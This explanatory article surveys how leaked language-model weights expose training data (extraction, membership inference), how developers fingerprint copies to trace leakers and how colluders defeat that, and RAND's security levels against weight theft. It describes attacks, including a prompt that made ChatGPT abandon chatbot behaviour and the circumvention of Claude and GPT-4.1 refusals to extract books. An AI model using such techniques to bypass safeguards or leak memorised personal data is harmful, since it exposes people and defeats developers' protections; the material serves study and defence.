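In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched for extractable text in the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had already published. They generated 600,000 samples and looked for memorised text among them. Picking the samples to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly, because language models also assign high probability to endless repetition. The researchers did better by comparing GPT-2's probability with a second measure, such as a smaller model's probability or how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A passage was probably memorised if it was highly predictable for GPT-2 but not by the second measure.

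*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* checked 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2 by searching for them online and asking OpenAI to look for them in the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 named individuals in text other than news stories, and 16 gave private people's contact details. Some of the memorised passages each appeared in only one training document.

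The attack used the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to text and did not inspect the weights, so it would also have worked on a hosted model that reported probabilities.

### Millions of passages from LLaMA and other models

Carlini and colleagues checked their candidates by hand, which limited how many they could find. Nasr and colleagues automated the check. They prompted nine models that had public training data with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model and searched the training data for matches. They then did the same with models whose training data was secret, but searched 9 terabytes of web text instead. That text didn't include all the training data, so they probably undercounted how much of it the models reproduced.

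The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced about 2.9 million different memorised sequences of 50 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter version about 630,000. A 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model produced about 109,000. Nasr and colleagues attribute OPT's lower count to its shorter training. The sequences can overlap, so one long passage may count many times.

They also measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the preceding text. In a sample of GPT-Neo's training data, 5,010 passages were discoverable. Random prompting recovered just over a third of those, along with 618 passages that the test for discoverable text had missed. This required generating several hundred billion tokens, which a host would probably notice.

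Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries, including personal details of dozens of people. They used an unusual prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched text from the web. Training it as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as safety training hides dangerous abilities.

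### Computing the probability of a passage

The main thing weights add is an exact measurement. The probability *q* that a model will produce a whole 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Someone with the weights can run the model once over the passage and read off the probability of each of its 50 tokens, without generating any text. The product of these probabilities, *q*, is about 0.5% if each is 90% and about 61% if each is 99%. A model rarely gives such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless it has memorised them.

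Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use *q* to work out how many samples an attacker needs. The chance that a passage fails to appear in *n* samples is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, just as it was the chance that none of *n* recipients leaks a file. To see the passage at least once with 90% probability, the attacker needs:

*n* ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *q*)

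| Probability of the passage (*q*) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

If a hosted service hides probabilities, the attacker has to collect these samples one by one, and the host can limit how many they get. With a limit of 100, a passage with a *q* of 1% would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once, but one with a *q* of 0.1% would have less than a 10% chance. The attacker also has to recognise the real passage among the wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is easy for some secrets, because a thief can test whether a credit card number works.

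An attacker can compute *q* only for a passage they already have, so it is most useful for confirming a suspicion, for example that a developer trained on a particular author's book. It can also help someone who has a list of guesses. If the former colleague in the earlier example knew all but the last four digits of the phone number, they could compute *q* for all 10,000 possible endings and see whether one stood out.

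### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if *q* was at least 0.1%.

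Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. In Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released openly in 2024, 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages with a *q* of at least 1%. In the leaked 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figure was 25%. Anyone who downloaded the leaked model and knew the lines before a passage in that quarter of the book could therefore expect to recover the passage within 230 samples. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, was below 0.4% in both models.

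Cooper and colleagues also tested books published after Llama 3.1's training had ended, to make sure they were not counting lucky guesses. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

This test uses half of the text to recover the other half, so it isn't a practical way to copy a book. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and let it continue. It wrote out nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and which commercial services don't normally offer. They doubt that many people would copy a book this way, since there are easier ways to pirate one.

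Exact matches also understate what a model reveals, because a copy with one word changed can be just as damaging. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA has a 14% chance of producing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 36% chance of producing it or a close variant. Measuring such risks by sampling can take 100,000 outputs per passage. With access to the probabilities at every step, beam search gives a useful minimum estimate using about as much computation as 20 outputs. For one open model, counting close variants raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from 1.42% to 2.57%.

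### Books in commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four hosted models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They could not see token probabilities and had little control over how the services chose tokens. They gave each model only the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

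| Hosted model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | About $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped again at the end of the first chapter. The figures come from single runs with different settings, so they don't show which model is safest. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, and most of the team's attempts on other books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

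These results weaken the argument that hosting a model protects its training data. Even without the weights, an outsider may be able to extract strongly memorised text for a few dollars. Having the weights helps more with text that the model rarely produces.

Weights also let people fine-tune a chatbot so that it stops withholding memorised text. Cooper agrees that this can work, citing an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. But Cooper disputes a widely noticed claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models can reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. That figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that could have given away the wording. The paper also did not include a control test on books the models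 had never seen. Cooper does accept the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means testing whether a model was trained on a particular record. It reveals less than extraction, but the answer can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

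Membership inference tests work poorly on models trained once on an enormous collection. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to compare models trained on a given record with models that were not. They scored their test by how often it ranked a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Under typical training conditions, the test stayed below 0.7. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

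Fine-tuning usually goes over a small dataset several times, which makes its records much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports scores of up to 0.99. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's best guess is wrong. Even at these tokens, the correct token's probability has usually risen if the record was in the training data. The test divides the total rise in log-probability by the total fall and classifies the record as training data if the result is high enough. For example, changes of +0.8, +0.4 and −0.3 at three such tokens give 1.2 / 0.3 = 4.

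On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the test identified 66.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, an attacker who tested 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, would correctly flag 663 and wrongly flag 990. Only 40% of the flagged records would have been in the training data. The test is more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was used in training.

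The attacker needs the original model and the fine-tuned model's token probabilities. If the fine-tuned model was built on an open-weight model, the original is already public, and a leaked copy of the fine-tuned version supplies the probabilities. Offering the model through a service that hides its probabilities helps, but perhaps only temporarily. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that tests using probabilities did much better than earlier tests that used only text. However, its own text-only test scored 0.64, about the same as several tests that used probabilities.

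### Models tuned on private data

Meta trained LLaMA on publicly available text, so the leak added little to what a determined searcher could already find online. Extraction can still do harm. Carlini and colleagues note that a person may publish a phone number as the contact for a software project without wanting a chatbot to give it to strangers.

Leaking a model that a company has tuned on customer emails or medical notes poses a different risk, because it may expose text that has never been public. Such text is also easier to recover. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuned models revealed personal data at higher rates than their base models.

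Weights can also reveal something about the fine-tuning data even if nobody runs the model. When the toy model's first weight fell from 2.93 to 2.30, the change held information about the examples that caused it. Someone could look for public texts that would push the original weights in the same direction. Morris, Yin and colleagues did this with real models in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), using only the original and fine-tuned weights and a large collection of web documents.

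In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news articles by topic. A model trained on randomly chosen documents got 65% right, one trained on the documents Morris and colleagues selected got 80%, and the best comparison model got 88%. The method finds public substitutes for the training data, so it would not reveal a customer's actual emails, but it could still help a competitor rebuild a specialised model. *WARP* (2026) uses weights to estimate what mix of subjects a developer trained on, which could be a trade secret.

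Extraction matters less if an intruder also gets the training data, as may have happened in the first Fireworks AI breach.

### Remedies before and after a leak

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated text more readily, but the benefit is uneven. OpenAI removed duplicate documents before training GPT-2, yet Carlini and colleagues still found memorised passages from just one document. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia, one of them trained on deduplicated data, and found that each produced about 1.3 million memorised sequences.

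Developers can also delete names and other personal details before training. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* warns that attackers can often work out the missing details from the surrounding text.

An easy precaution when fine-tuning is to train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, a method known as LoRA. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of the training records when they had fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% when they had used LoRA. For the larger Llama 2, the share identified fell from 99.0% to 17.6%, so a considerable risk remained.

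Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. Let *D* be the training data and *D*′ the same data without one person's records. In the simplest version, for any set *S* of possible final weights:

Pr(weights from *D* are in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(weights from *D*′ are in *S*)

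A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's data was used. If ε is 1, studying the weights can raise that estimate to at most 73%, whatever method the attacker uses. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection, although actual attacks may fall far short of that limit. A small ε makes large models less accurate, so developers tend to choose a higher value.

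The guarantee suits models that might leak because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the developer has to apply it during training, and has to remove duplicates and personal details before training.

Developers can try to make a finished model unlearn a person's data, but if that person asks for erasure after a leak, the leaked copies still contain whatever the model had memorised. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) adds that unlearning by retraining is costly, and that the results of quicker methods are hard to verify. Unlearning can also leave other people's records more exposed.

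### Weights under European data-protection law

European data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The board accepted that whether a model is anonymous may depend on whether it is public or internal.

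In July 2026 the board published draft guidelines on anonymisation for consultation. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another, depending on what each could do with it. Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE examined what this means for AI models, writing as technical experts and leaving the legal conclusions to others.

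They contrast a company that ships its weights to customers with one that answers queries. A query service can control who uses the model and what it returns, so it is easier to argue that a hosted model is anonymous for its users. The argument has gaps, because attackers can spread their queries over many accounts and keep the answers they have already received. The draft also leaves unclear whether a regulator should assess a model's weights or only its answers.

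A company can offer test results as evidence, but Brännvall and colleagues caution that a failed attack may only mean the attack was weak. If a membership test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, a company that runs it on 1,000 training records should expect one false alarm, so a few people whose data really is exposed would not stand out. Average results can also hide a handful of unusual records at high risk. The researchers want companies to validate such tests on models with a known amount of leakage before relying on them.

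A gated release falls between the two cases. Brännvall and colleagues say that a company sharing a model with a known partner can base its assessment on that partner's means, including any controls on how the partner uses the model. If the partner then leaks the weights, that assessment no longer applies to everyone who holds them, and the company would have to consider what anyone might extract.

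## Tracing a leaked copy to its source, since 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day. The model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, so people wanted to know who had made it. It used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and some users guessed that "Miqu" was short for "Mistral quantised". Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

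Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a different explanation a few days later. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the company appeared to have no plans to get the files removed. Mensch only left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

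Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, and he did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had identified the source. Each customer's copy may have carried a different mark, or all the copies may have carried the same one, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. The company could also have found the employee without a watermark, since it had few customers to ask.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the poster had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had shared a quantised version with its partners, in which case the file would have had the mark from the start. Neither offered evidence. Other people converted the file back to 16 bits, which would not have removed a mark because the conversion stores essentially the same rounded numbers in a larger format.

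LLaMA's weights probably carried no mark identifying the recipient. Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones, told The Verge that they matched. If Meta had marked each recipient's weights, the two copies would have differed, so an exact match of every file would rule out a mark. It is unclear how closely Di Ferrante compared them.

Analytics India Magazine nevertheless reported, without giving a source, that the leaker had included a "unique identifier code" that Meta used to track down leakers. The magazine may have meant the personal download link that Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, found in the torrent. Presser assumed that Meta kept a list of the links it had issued and could look up the leaker, but Meta has not confirmed this. The link was weaker evidence than a mark in the weights would have been, because the leaker could have left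 it out of the torrent and someone other than its recipient could have used it.

### Two ways to mark a copy

A recipient fingerprint is a mark in one recipient's copy of the weights that lets the developer match a leaked copy to that recipient. The developer can make this mark by slightly changing some of the weights. For example, it might choose ten weights and raise each one by 0.001 to write a 1 or lower it by 0.001 to write a 0. If the first weight of the earlier toy model, 2.93, is one of the ten, some recipients get 2.931 and others get 2.929. After a leak, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and reads off the ten digits, which identify the recipient. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers, and recipients don't know which weights the developer changed.

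A practical scheme also has to work if someone rearranges the model. Someone can reorder a model's internal units, or double one set of weights and halve another, without changing its answers, but the developer would then find the wrong numbers in the marked positions. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculated their marks from products of weights that stay the same after such changes. The Lenovo researchers gave each user a separate secret key and added noise elsewhere to hide the marked positions. In their comparison, two earlier schemes survived fine-tuning and quantisation but failed when someone reordered the weights or combined several copies.

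A developer can also mark each recipient's copy by fine-tuning it on a different set of secret prompts and replies. This works even when someone runs the leaked model behind their own service, because the developer only has to send the prompts and read the replies.

The replies need to be unusual enough that other models wouldn't give them, but very strange ones take more retraining and do more damage to the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) chose replies that were sensible but uncommon. For each prompt, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which together had a probability of 80%, and picked one of the next three at random.

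An unmarked model should give the chosen reply no more than a third of the time, since it has no information about which of the three the developer picked. If the developer tests *M* prompts, picks each reply from *k* candidates and claims the model when more than *m* replies match, then:

chance of a false claim ≤ exp(−(2 / *M*) × (*m* − *M* / *k*)²)

With 100 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance is at most about one in 1.5 million.

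### Which model it is and whose copy it was

That calculation gives the chance that a developer will claim an unrelated model as its own, but not the chance of blaming the wrong recipient. Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" both for working out which model a file descends from and for the separate problem of working out whose copy it was.

A developer can often identify a leaked model without having marked it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that compare a model's own features, such as its weights or answers, without any secret key. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested such methods on models that people had fine-tuned, pruned (made smaller by removing parts), quantised or merged. One method rated every fine-tuned model as almost identical to its original, while another, which compares the weights directly, found almost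 no similarity after pruning.

If every recipient of LLaMA had the same file, even a perfect test of this kind could have shown only that a company was running Meta's model, not who had leaked it. In the Miqu case, users could link the model to Mistral by its prompt format, but they couldn't use the format to identify the customer. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both leaks and argues that proving ownership shows that someone broke the rules but not who did.

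### False accusations

A code that identifies one of 1,000 recipients needs only 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For 10,000 recipients, 14 bits are enough. The ten marked weights in the example above could therefore identify any of 1,000 recipients if the developer read every bit correctly.

If someone has altered the leaked copy, the developer may have to rely on a statistical test to trace it. Suppose the test always flags the true source but also flags 0.1% of innocent recipients. With 1,000 recipients, it flags about one innocent recipient along with the source, so each suspect has about a 50% chance of being the source. With 10,000 recipients, it flags about ten innocent recipients along with the source, and each suspect's chance falls to about one in 11.

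If there are *n* recipients and the test flags a share *f* of the innocent ones, the share of flagged recipients who are guilty is about 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *f*).

| Innocent recipients flagged | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Longer codes make false accusations less likely. If each recipient gets a random 30-bit code, the chance that a particular innocent person's code matches the one in the leaked copy is about one in a billion. Among 10,000 recipients, the chance of any such match is about one in 107,000. Each bit the developer can't read doubles that chance, so with ten unreadable bits it rises to about 1%.

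A list of two suspects would still help an investigator, who could check when each downloaded the file and who else had access to it, but the list would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

### Why more recipients make tracing harder

A recipient fingerprint identifies a copy, but several people may have access to that copy. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers in 100 laboratories, ten people can use each laboratory's copy, so even a perfectly readable mark leaves ten suspects. The laboratory would need its own records to narrow them down. Only a few customers received Miqu, but each may have had many employees who could copy it.

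If someone steals a recipient's account or breaks into their computer and leaks the model, the mark identifies the victim. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024), which studies models that several parties train together, notes that one person could also pose as several participants and collect differently marked copies. A developer that approves thousands of applicants based only on an email address would have trouble preventing someone from doing the same with fake accounts.

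The leaker can also alter the file. If they round the toy model's first weight to a whole number, both 2.931 and 2.929 become 3, and the digit disappears. If they average the marked copy with an unmarked one, 2.931 becomes 2.9305, and the mark is half as strong. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, possibly by much more than 0.001. Developers therefore spread each digit over many weights, so that part of the signal remains after individual weights change.

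### Recipients who compare their copies

Two recipients who work together can find marks by comparing their copies. If a weight is 2.931 in one copy and 2.929 in the other, they know it carries a digit of the code, and averaging the two numbers restores the original 2.93. They can't see the marks on which their copies agree. With random codes of 1s and 0s, two copies agree on about half the digits, but five copies all agree on only about one in 16, so each additional colluder leaves the developer fewer intact marks for tracing the leak.

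A mixture of several codes can also resemble the code of someone who wasn't involved. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that averaging just two personally marked audio copies made five tracing systems fail in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials. A trial counted as a failure if the decoded mark matched no user or an innocent one.

According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), Boneh and Shaw designed the first fairly practical solution to this problem in the late 1990s. The length of their code grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos later found a code whose length grows only with the square of that number, and proved that no code can have a slower rate of growth.

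In a Tardos code, the developer chooses a secret probability for each position. In one position, 90% of recipients might get a 1, and in another only 20%. The developer then draws each recipient's digits at random using these probabilities. After a leak, the usual scoring method raises a recipient's score wherever their digit matches the leaked copy's and lowers it wherever it doesn't. A match on a rare digit earns more points than a match on a common one.

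An innocent recipient's score stays around zero, with random swings that grow in proportion to √*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the code's length. The colluders' combined score grows in proportion to *ℓ*, because every digit in the leaked copy came from one of them. With *c* colluders, each one's share is proportional to *ℓ*/*c*. For the colluders to stand out, *ℓ*/*c* has to be well above √*ℓ*, so *ℓ* has to be well above *c*².

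*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the length of Tardos's original code as:

*ℓ* = 100 × *c*² × ln(*n* / ε)

Here *n* is the number of recipients and ε is the developer's maximum acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. With 1,000 recipients and an ε of 0.1%, the logarithm is 13.8. To catch two colluders, the developer needs 100 × 4 × 13.8, or about 5,500 digits, compared with 10 bits when nobody colludes. Catching ten would take about 138,000 digits, 25 times as many. Having ten times as many recipients would add only 17%. The number of digits therefore depends far more on the number of colluders than on the number of recipients, although a longer recipient list makes it easier for colluders to find one another.

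Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues calculated in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about a fifth as long would typically achieve the same error rates. Better ways of reading the code have since reduced the factor of 100 to about 2, but the length still grows with the square of the number of colluders.

In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) used Tardos-based codes to trace leaked neural networks by querying them. They proposed that an owner could first collect evidence this way and then use it to gain access to the suspected copy.

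### How many marks fit, and which ones survive

A model with billions of weights has room for thousands of digits. The number of secret questions is more limited, because the developer has to train the model on each one. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of performance. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most before the model got much worse, or used strings of random words that a host could easily filter out.

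Fine-tuning erased some of the pairs. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, over 60% still worked. With 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, compared with 9% for an older design that used random replies. A developer also needs spare pairs because a pair used to prove a case may become public, and anyone running another leaked copy can then block it.

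To catch colluders, Nasery and colleagues put each pair in the copies of a random selection of recipients, so that any small group would probably share some pairs. They simulated 2,048 recipients, three of whom colluded by running their copies side by side. When the copies disagreed, the colluders gave the majority answer, gave the minority answer or refused to reply. The developer almost always identified at least one of the three if each copy contained about 500 pairs.

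Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. A mathematical guarantee requires about 770 times as many pairs for five colluders as for three. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because running five models costs five times as much as running one. That is a reasonable assumption about a commercial service, but people who want to post a file on 4chan can average their copies once and share the result, with no extra running costs.

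*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) describes a more rigid approach, in which every pair of copies shares at least two secret questions. This requires at least *N*(*N* − 1) questions for *N* copies, so a developer with 1,000 recipients would need 999,000 questions in total and 1,998 in each copy.

The work of preparing each copy also limits how many copies a developer can mark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, point out that most earlier methods of teaching a model secret answers need a separate training run for each recipient, which could mean thousands of runs for one model. They trained a second model to turn a written description of the secret prompt and reply into the necessary weight changes in a single step. The developer then adds those changes to the recipient's copy.

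Liu and colleagues also avoided a separate training run for each copy. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of weights called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. In a marked copy, a secret prompt makes the router pick a particular expert, and that choice represents one digit of the recipient's code. The standard code has 16 digits with four possible values each, enough for about 4.3 billion copies. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes once, one for each value of each digit, and adds 16 of them to each copy.

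Liu and colleagues timed the training on two models, where it took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on one data-centre chip. Preparing a recipient's copy then took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. With unaltered copies, the method identified the right recipient every time, even among 10,000. It also recovered 234 of 240 complete codes using only the model's text output, to simulate a model running behind someone else's service.

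The developer can read the code in a leaked file by watching the router or comparing the weights with the original. The table shows the share of digits each method recovered after an attack.

| Attack | Watching the router | Comparing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 300 steps | At least 98% | Not reported |
| Removing the 25% of experts used least in the marked layers | 69–77% | 100% |
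| Removing the 50% used least | 33–59% | 100% |
| Quantising the marked weights to 4 bits | Little or no loss | 100% |

The marks made the models slightly worse. On average, the models kept 96.9% of their accuracy across four tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. But one model's programming score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and another's reading score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. Customers might object to paying for a model that its developer had weakened to monitor them.

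Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights of several recipients' copies. The next table gives the largest group in which they identified every colluder in every trial.

| Recipients | Standard code: 16 digits with 4 possible values, 64 sets of weight changes | Alternative code: 12 digits with 16 possible values, 192 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 colluders | 64 colluders |
| 1,000 | 8 colluders | 50 colluders |
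| 10,000 | 5 colluders | 20 colluders |

These codes have at most 16 digits, while Tardos's formula requires thousands. They can be so short because averaging leaves a trace of every colluder. If three of four colluders have the same value for a digit, the mark for that value remains at three-quarters of its full strength, which the developer can measure. Tardos's code, by contrast, is designed to work however the colluders choose among their digits. Guo and colleagues mention alternatives to averaging, such as pasting together parts of different copies or taking the middle value of each weight. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested both averaged copies and copies assembled from randomly chosen layers, and found that simply embedding a mark in each copy was not enough to trace colluders.

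Comparing the weights also works only while the unmarked original stays secret, because anyone who obtained it could subtract it from their own copy and find the marks. A developer that later publishes the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would therefore have to publish a marked version.

The fine-tuning test was mild, at 300 steps with two examples per step, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing a marked copy merged with an unrelated model. Marks that do well in their inventors' tests may also do worse against a determined attacker. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten published schemes and evaded 65% to 100% of the checks, depending on the scheme. Their attacks hid the marks from someone who could only query the model, so a developer with the leaked file might still have found them.

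### Whether traceability deters leaks

A recipient fingerprint can discourage a leak only if the recipient knows or suspects it is there. The Miqu leak happened despite a watermark, but it is not publicly known whether the employee was aware of the watermark. The person who leaked LLaMA apparently included their own download link, which looks more like carelessness than a decision to risk being caught.

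Developers can tell recipients that their copies carry marks without revealing where the marks are. Even an unreliable mark may then deter some people from leaking, because someone with a single copy cannot be sure they have removed it. The warning works less well on someone who obtained the copy through a stolen or fake account. It may also fail with someone who shares a copy with many colleagues and expects them all to be suspected.

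To be deterred, a leaker must also expect a penalty. A fingerprint could make it easier to enforce existing licences such as Stability AI's for SDXL 0.9, which made recipients liable for certain losses. A business customer could lose money and its contract, but an employee who leaks the model may risk only their job. Mensch's mild response to Miqu probably did little to deter other customers' employees.

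It is unclear whether anyone has been publicly punished for leaking model weights. VentureBeat and The Decoder mention no action against the employee who leaked Miqu. A few days after the LLaMA leak, Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta did not seem to have acted on the identifier, and Meta's later takedown requests targeted copies of the model and a download script. Meta, Mistral or Mistral's customer may have punished someone privately. A private penalty might stop that person from leaking again, but other recipients would not hear about it.

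## Protecting the developer's own copies, 2024 to 2026

A developer that shares its weights with nobody has no recipients who could leak them. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its most capable models to anyone except its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used those models through an API. But some staff and machines must work with the weights to train or run a model, so insiders and intruders become the main danger. Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, published in July 2023, called for protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies".

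### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. It drew on past cases and interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

Attackers use many methods familiar from other industries. They exploit software that a company hasn't updated, trick employees into giving up passwords, or find a less protected copy of a file. They can also get in through a supplier or a building's equipment. Intruders entered the retailer Target's network through the heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

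Spies can also bribe employees, threaten them, or train their own agents to apply for jobs. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and choose a story that suits the target. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might hand over a model, believing this will make it more open. Screening staff for foreign loyalties would not catch such a person.

The experts rated how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight of the 38 methods feasible only for state-level attackers. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but much less about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of staff. They agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

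### Five security levels

RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept on servers and never on laptops; checks for stray copies |
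| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage hardware; a physical limit on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

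Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer is independent if it would still work after every other layer had failed. Independent layers protect a company against an attacker who knows of a flaw that nobody else has found.

RAND meant the levels as a rough guide, not a standard for certifying companies. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

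The security level that the leading developers have reached is uncertain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, but this is one commentator's estimate. RAND's later study of how to protect research methods suggests only that most of these developers might already take the measures required at the lower levels.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

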